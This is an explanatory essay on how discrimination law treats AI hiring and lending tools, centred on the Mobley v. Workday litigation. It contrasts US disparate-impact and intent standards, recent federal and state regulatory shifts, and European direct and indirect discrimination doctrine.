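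Even a clear failure of the four-fifths rule does not prove intent or illegality. The screener's ratio would be 0.66 regardless of how the screener was developed or whether the employer had a good business reason for using postcodes. Passing the rule across the whole hiring process does not protect an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not excuse a discriminatory test at one stage by promoting enough Black workers at the end. An employer that used a biased screener and then corrected the imbalance at interview could face the same problem.

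Most of the argument about a predictive model would concern the business justification and the alternative. Suppose the warehouse keeps its postcode screener because it holds yearly turnover to 30%. A worker's expert rebuilds the screener without postcodes and finds that it would pass 39% of white and 36% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.92, while turnover would rise to 31%. Neither side would have to address the managers' motives. The worker could argue that one extra percentage point of turnover is a small drawback, and the employer could reply that a less accurate screener does not serve its needs equally well.

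Regulators can also skip these steps by settling, as the Justice Department did when Meta agreed to numerical limits on how skewed the delivery of its housing ads could be.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on AI hiring tools, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), has tested both routes in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

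The speed suggests that no person read that application, but software could reject someone just as quickly for lacking a qualification. The long run of rejections is also weaker evidence than it seems. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which come from a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about 375 of every million people who sent 100 applications would get no offers, as Mobley did. The number would be higher if they were applying for competitive jobs. His record justifies an inquiry, but only a comparison between groups could show discrimination.

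In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and did not allow Mobley to amend them. Mobley had argued that Workday knew or should have known what its tools were doing. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage, the judge found no facts that plausibly showed intent, and awareness of an effect was not enough. *Feeney* drew the same distinction between intending an effect and being aware of it.

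The disparate-impact claims survived. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling meant only that Mobley had described a specific practice, a disparity and a plausible link between them.

Workday also argued that the employment statutes did not cover it because it only sold software. The judge disagreed, because the statutes apply to an employer's agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting applicants. She did not accept the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Before ruling, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she had asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Without liability for agents, that vendor might escape liability because it was not the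 employer, and an employer unaware of the screening might escape a claim of intentional discrimination.

*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes a limit to the ruling. Workday can be an agent for what its own AI does, but not for screening by criteria that an employer chose. If an employer tells the software to reject anyone without a driving licence, the employer has to defend that choice.

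In May 2025, the judge let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of a nationwide collective, a group that people must choose to join. Workday had objected that employers use its tools differently and that applicants vary in their qualifications. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) held that the applicants nonetheless shared the central question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40. Workday had also speculated that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people, but the judge wrote that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case.

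The main rulings of 2026 mostly helped the applicants, with one important exception.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| March | Job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA |
| June 1 | Attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data |
| June 22 | Claims under Californian law and a claim about proxies for illness can proceed |
| July 6 | Workday cannot appeal early against the March ruling |

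The March ruling could still be challenged later. HR Dive reported that Workday had argued the ADEA does not cover job applicants, because Congress had tried and failed to extend it to them. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have ruled that applicants cannot bring such claims. If a higher court agreed with them, the age collective would lose its legal basis, regardless of how the software treats older applicants.

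Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the June 22 decision in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday can be liable under California's employment law without its customers first being found liable, because an agent is responsible for its own conduct. The judge also allowed Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, to allege that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that fit treatment and recovery. The judge dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday had discriminated in hiring its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

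### A case without the numbers

Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools treat any group worse. On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Unlike the age collective in the case, which more than 15,000 people have joined, a class can include people who have not signed up. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two replies that Workday filed on November 10. One opposes the classes, and the other asks the judge to break up the age collective. The judge will hear both on March 9, 2027.

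Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those 15,000 people, because each employer decides whether to turn the features on. It says the three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. These are one side's arguments, but if they are right, the plaintiffs have no measured gap between age groups, and their age claim cannot yet pass the first step of a disparate-impact case.

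Workday's most interesting argument is that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes the rejections weaker evidence that the feature caused them, since applicants were evidently rejected without it too. But the feature could still put older applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose employers with the feature off interview 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, while similar employers with it on interview 10% and 5%. Older applicants would report many rejections from both groups of employers, yet the age gap would be 3 points wider where the feature was on. To find such a difference, the plaintiffs need applicants' ages and outcomes from both groups.

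The plaintiffs have had trouble getting data like these. According to Strydom, the judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers and Workday is not free to access them. The judge also ruled that the company's bias tests were privileged, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. The plaintiffs' lawyers may be partly to blame. In January 2026, the judge said the evidence suggested that they had been "asleep at the wheel".

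The privilege ruling may let other companies keep evidence of what they knew out of court by running their audits through their lawyers. Companies can reasonably argue that they would test less if every result could be used against them in court. But the same protection would cover a company that found a serious gap and did not fix it.

### The American shift towards intent

Seyfarth Shaw notes that the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's claims against Workday. But on April 23, 2025, while the case was pending, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

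The order's main argument, which the Justice Department later made about Title VII, is that fear of liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. Critics dispute this and also argue that motives are easy to hide, so measuring effects catches deliberate discrimination that nobody could otherwise prove. This point is especially strong for masking, in which an employer deliberately picks an innocuous-looking proxy, because a worker who challenges the proxy's impact does not have to find out why the employer chose it.

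Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The judge certified the Workday collective about three weeks after the order. But most rejected applicants cannot afford experts and years of litigation, so the law loses much of its practical effect for them when a regulator stops investigating unintentional discrimination.

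On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for loans and, according to the National Consumer Law Center, practically ends for-profit lenders' special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) calls it the most significant revision since Congress passed the Act in 1974.

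The CFPB bases its position on the wording of the Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* reported the agency's view that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit tests based on effects. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and lacks the broader language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on elsewhere. The old regulation, however, cited evidence from the Act's legislative history that Congress had wanted an effects test like the one in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The CFPB's textual argument is respectable, but the agency is abandoning an interpretation that lenders had worked under for about half a century.

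The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on May 27, asking a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority. The National Consumer Law Center says they also argue that the agency failed to answer substantive comments on its proposal. The Alliance warns that the rule increases the risk from lending algorithms. Two of the other plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell services that test for such risks, so they have a commercial interest as well as expertise.

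Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of equally creditworthy Black applicants because of a shopping pattern it learned from old data. Under the previous rule, the lender had to justify using that pattern and consider alternatives. Under the new rule, the gap alone does not violate Regulation B. Choosing the pattern to exclude Black borrowers would still be intentional discrimination, but someone would have to prove the lender's intent.

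Colorado has also retreated. Its 2024 AI law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This was in effect a negligence standard, so a company that never checked its hiring tool could have broken the law without knowing of any bias. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but objected that it regulated the results of AI regardless of intent, whereas discrimination law generally focused on intentional conduct. Businesses complained that the duty was costly and vague. Supporters argued that companies should have to look for problems first because applicants cannot see inside these systems. In 2026, the state replaced the duty with narrower requirements that focus on telling people about automated decisions.

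A federal order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies an intent test to what language models write. Developers that sell models to federal agencies must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in their output, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. Supporters argue that the government should not buy systems that put a political aim ahead of accuracy. Critics object that officials must decide what counts as ideological, and that the order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out.

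Gemini also shows why this test would be hard to apply. Google intended the tuning but, by its own account, not the historical errors, so an official might find a violation or an accident depending on which of the two they examined. The order at least encourages the right kind of evidence, because companies can meet its openness requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. It barely addresses slants that a model picks up from its training data without anyone intending them.

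### New Jersey and Europe

New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025, its civil rights agency adopted rules clarifying that the state's Law Against Discrimination prohibits unjustified disparate impact, whatever the intent, in areas including employment, housing and credit. The rules expressly cover automated decision tools. A company operating nationwide may therefore have to justify an unintentional disparity to a state regulator even if a federal regulator ignores it.

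Under European law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither requires a motive to discriminate. The distinction matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination on general grounds but can usually defend direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions.

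The British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) shows how far this departs from *Feeney*. The council offered free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that its good intentions were irrelevant. The court found direct sex discrimination because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

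European courts can also make discrimination easier to prove when a company holds all the evidence. In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice considered a pay system in which workers could not tell how their employer set their wages. It ruled that if a woman showed that women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant had no automatic right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a judge could take into account an employer's complete refusal to disclose information.

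Mobley would not automatically win under these rules. *Danfoss* still requires statistics, which the age claim apparently lacks, and under *Meister* a court may, but need not, draw an inference from silence. But the rules would give a company like Workday more reason to produce data that helped its case.

### Whether existing law can reach a learned bias

Legal scholars disagree about whether algorithms make discrimination easier or harder to prove. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that they can make it easier. A human recruiter may not know why one applicant seemed better than another, and may lie about it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the outcome it was trained to predict, the training data and the inputs, then change an applicant's details and run the decision again. Kleinberg and colleagues say this depends on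 regulators requiring companies to keep the records and let investigators examine them.

The Workday case supports the view that software may be easier to examine than a recruiter, but only for someone who has access to it. The judge certified the collective partly because one system can be put to a common test, which would be impossible for thousands of recruiters with their own prejudices. However, the plaintiffs have not been able to run that test.

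Barocas and Selbst were more pessimistic in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They argued that disparate treatment does not fit most learned bias, because nobody intends it, and that disparate impact may not help much either. If an employer's model predicts some aspect of job performance well, a court may accept it as job-related. A worker would then need to find a less discriminatory alternative that works about as well, which is difficult without the employer's data.

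The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, which fits the first half of this prediction. His impact claims survived, but that does not refute the second half, because Workday has not yet had to justify its tools. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advertisement, and a court could easily see that as job-related. The plaintiffs would have a better chance against a tool that learned to rank applicants higher when they resemble an employer's existing staff. They allege that Workday trains its AI this way, which Workday disputes.

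*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that some learned bias is direct discrimination under British and EU law, although lawyers had mostly assumed it was indirect. Its reasons are that motive is irrelevant and that some proxies are so closely tied to a protected characteristic that using them amounts to using the characteristic. State pension age was such a proxy in the *James* case. Amazon's experimental tool, which marked down graduates of two women's colleges, is a plausible modern example. If a court found that such a tool discriminated directly, the employer could not defend itself by showing that the proxy made its predictions more accurate.

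It is hard to decide how closely a feature must be tied to a protected characteristic for penalising it to count as direct discrimination. Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, an all-male, historically Black college. A tool that marked down its graduates would penalise only men, so the sex discrimination might well be direct. The link with race is strong but less exact, because a historically Black college can admit students of other races. His résumé also gives 1995 as his graduation year, a good but imperfect guide to age, since some people graduate at 40. Gaps in employment are a much weaker sign of illness, because people also take time off to raise children or look for work. A European court would probably treat a tool that penalised such gaps as indirectly discriminatory and let the employer try to justify it.

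British and EU law allow employers to justify even direct age discrimination in some circumstances. The argument would therefore help least with the age claim, which has attracted the most people to the Workday case. It would also require evidence that nobody has yet produced in public about which résumé details affect the results of Workday's tools.
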